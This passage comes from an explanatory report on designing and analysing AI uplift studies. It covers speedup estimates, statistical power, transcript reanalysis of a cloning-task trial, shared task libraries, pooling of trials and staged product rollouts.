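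People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using the older model reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8. The time limit counts only active human time, so a model that gets more done unattended will look faster on this measure even if the project takes just as long by the clock. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

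Measuring progress over time lets a trial express a difference in quality as a difference in hours, but the conversion depends on how quickly people are still improving. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of time, P = a + b ln t, at the same rate b for both models, and people using one model reach the same performance 1.8 times as fast. The difference in performance at eight hours is then b × ln(1.8), or about 0.6b. If b equals one standard deviation of the participants' results, the effect size d is 0.6 and a trial needs 44 people per model for 80% power. If b is half as large, the same speedup gives d = 0.3 and the trial needs 175 people per model. Planners should therefore choose a task on which people are still making steady progress when time runs out.

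Giving every participant the same task removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, but it measures the speedup only on that task. If the logarithm of the speedup varies between research tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a true speedup of 1.8 on one task is compatible with an average speedup across tasks from roughly 1.0 to 3.3, however many people take part.

If both arms have AI, a study can include people who would refuse to work without it, such as the heavy users missing from METR's second study. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that participants usually know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect the results. Comparing two models may also allow blinding, because researchers can put both behind the same interface and hide the models' names, although experienced users may recognize them.

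The comparison does not show how much either model helps relative to no AI. If people worked twice as fast with Opus 4.6 as they did unaided, a 1.8-fold advantage over it would make them 3.6 times as fast with the other model. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by 20%, they would be about 1.4 times as fast with the other model. To measure the speedup over unaided work, researchers need at least one comparison with it, on the same kind of task and with similar people.

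They could link later models to that comparison through a chain of trials, each comparing a new model with the one before, but the errors would accumulate. If each trial estimates the logarithm of its speedup with a standard error of 0.2, a chain of three has a standard error of √3 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the 95% interval for the overall speedup extends by a factor of about two in each direction. Even without the chain, comparing successive models can show a company that has already released the older one how much the new release would add, but not whether the older model was already too dangerous.

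### Reusing transcripts

Researchers can reanalyse the conversations and notes from a finished trial without recruiting more participants. In their reanalysis of the Active Site trial, Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed each participant's timeline and judged participants by what they used in their last attempt at the cloning task, not by what they had requested.

On the original coding, 56 people had requested the right materials and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The new coding found that only 29 people had an approach that could have worked. The same number succeeded, which raises the success rate to 41% and suggests that the models' advice was also partly to blame for the failures.

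The newer models examined gave better advice and coped better with badly written prompts, but people may still ignore good advice, misunderstand it or fail at the next step. A better answer would also have led to different follow-up questions, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies.

It is unclear how much better advice would have raised the success rate. Besides the 29 people, another 31 requested materials but used the wrong combination or method. If better advice had helped none of them to finish, 12 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have succeeded (16%). If it had helped all of them, 43 would have succeeded (56%). Applying the 41% success rate to all 60 people who requested materials gives about 25 successes (32%), but those who found the right approach despite poor advice may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also warn that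 people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

Ordinary work records are even cheaper than trial records, but they have no control group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff, all produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken on each task without AI, and the analysis compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

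If the model's estimates of how long work takes without AI are 50% too high, the estimated savings are also 50% too high, and adding more transcripts does not correct the error. The figures also cover only tasks on which people chose to use AI. Suppose such tasks would take up 40% of someone's working time without AI. Speeding them up 13-fold makes that person only about 1.6 times as fast overall (1/(0.6 + 0.4/13)). Even that figure is too high if some of the tasks were not worth doing without AI.

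### Shared task libraries

Designing and piloting tasks costs the same whether one team uses them or ten. Suppose $25,000 of the accountancy firm's fixed costs goes on task design. If five firms split that equally, each saves $20,000, enough to pay for 74 more trainees. Increasing the trial from 126 trainees to 200 lowers the smallest gain it can detect from 10 points to 7.9. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected large economies of scale from sharing tasks, but the paper warns that teams might settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters.

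*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a reusable set of about 50 software tasks. Researchers would estimate once how long each task takes without AI, then measure how long engineers need with each new model. The essay estimates that this would cost about $10,000 per model if tasks take an hour on average, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in a valuable field. If the estimates of unaided time are double the true times, every model's speedup will look twice as large, but comparisons between models will still be fair.

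That budget gives only modest precision. If completion times vary as much as in METR's first developer study, 50 results per model give 80% power only when one model makes people at least 1.4 times as fast as another. Using three engineers per task triples the cost and lowers that threshold to about 1.2. The study also needs different engineers for each model.

Tasks can also leak. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one benchmark early because a few participants had found its full questions online. A task library therefore needs private tasks and a steady supply of new ones, which reduces the saving.

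### Pooling results from several studies

Teams that cannot afford a large trial can combine several small ones. If k trials each have a standard error s, and the true effect varies between them with standard deviation τ, the average has a standard error of

√((s² + τ²)/k)

Suppose four firms each run the original trial with 40 trainees, which has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the assistant works equally well everywhere, the pooled standard error is 3.2 points, the same as in one trial of 160 people. If its effect varies between firms with a standard deviation of 5 points, the pooled standard error is 4.0 points. With that variation, a fifth firm's prediction of its own gain would have an interval of about 13 points on either side of the average.

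It is unclear how much effects vary between AI trials. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, another LessWrong essay, assumed that AI's effect on developers varies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, repeats of METR's first study could plausibly find that AI makes developers take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI did not improve. This range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is a reason not to treat the average of two or three studies as settled.

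Pooling trials works best when teams use comparable control conditions and outcomes, but it can fail if they all use the same tasks. In the earlier example with ten tasks, the choice of tasks alone left a standard error of 0.095 standard deviations. Ten trials that use those tasks share this error, and pooling them does not reduce it. Teams could avoid this problem and still have common standards if each drew a different random selection of tasks from a large library. They would also have to include unpublished results, because averaging only the significant findings from small trials would still exaggerate the effect.

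### Staged product rollouts

A staged release can provide thousands of participants without any recruitment. Paskov and colleagues note that it can be informative even if the company does not randomize who gets access first, as long as the order depends on something like server capacity or geography and not on who would benefit most.

Suppose the first offices to get an assistant improve from 56 to 68 points, while the offices still waiting improve from 56 to 60. Subtracting the waiting offices' 4-point gain from the first offices' 12-point gain gives an estimated effect of 8 points. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the assistant, which is doubtful if the company started with its most enthusiastic offices.

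Rollouts by office also provide less information than the number of employees suggests. If 2,000 employees work in 20 offices of 100, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05 within offices, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the sample provides about as much information as 336 independent people. Even with random assignment, the smallest difference the company can detect is about 6 points on the accountancy scale, compared with 2.5 points if it randomizes individuals. However, randomizing individuals makes it easier for colleagues to share the assistant, and either comparison ends once everyone has access.
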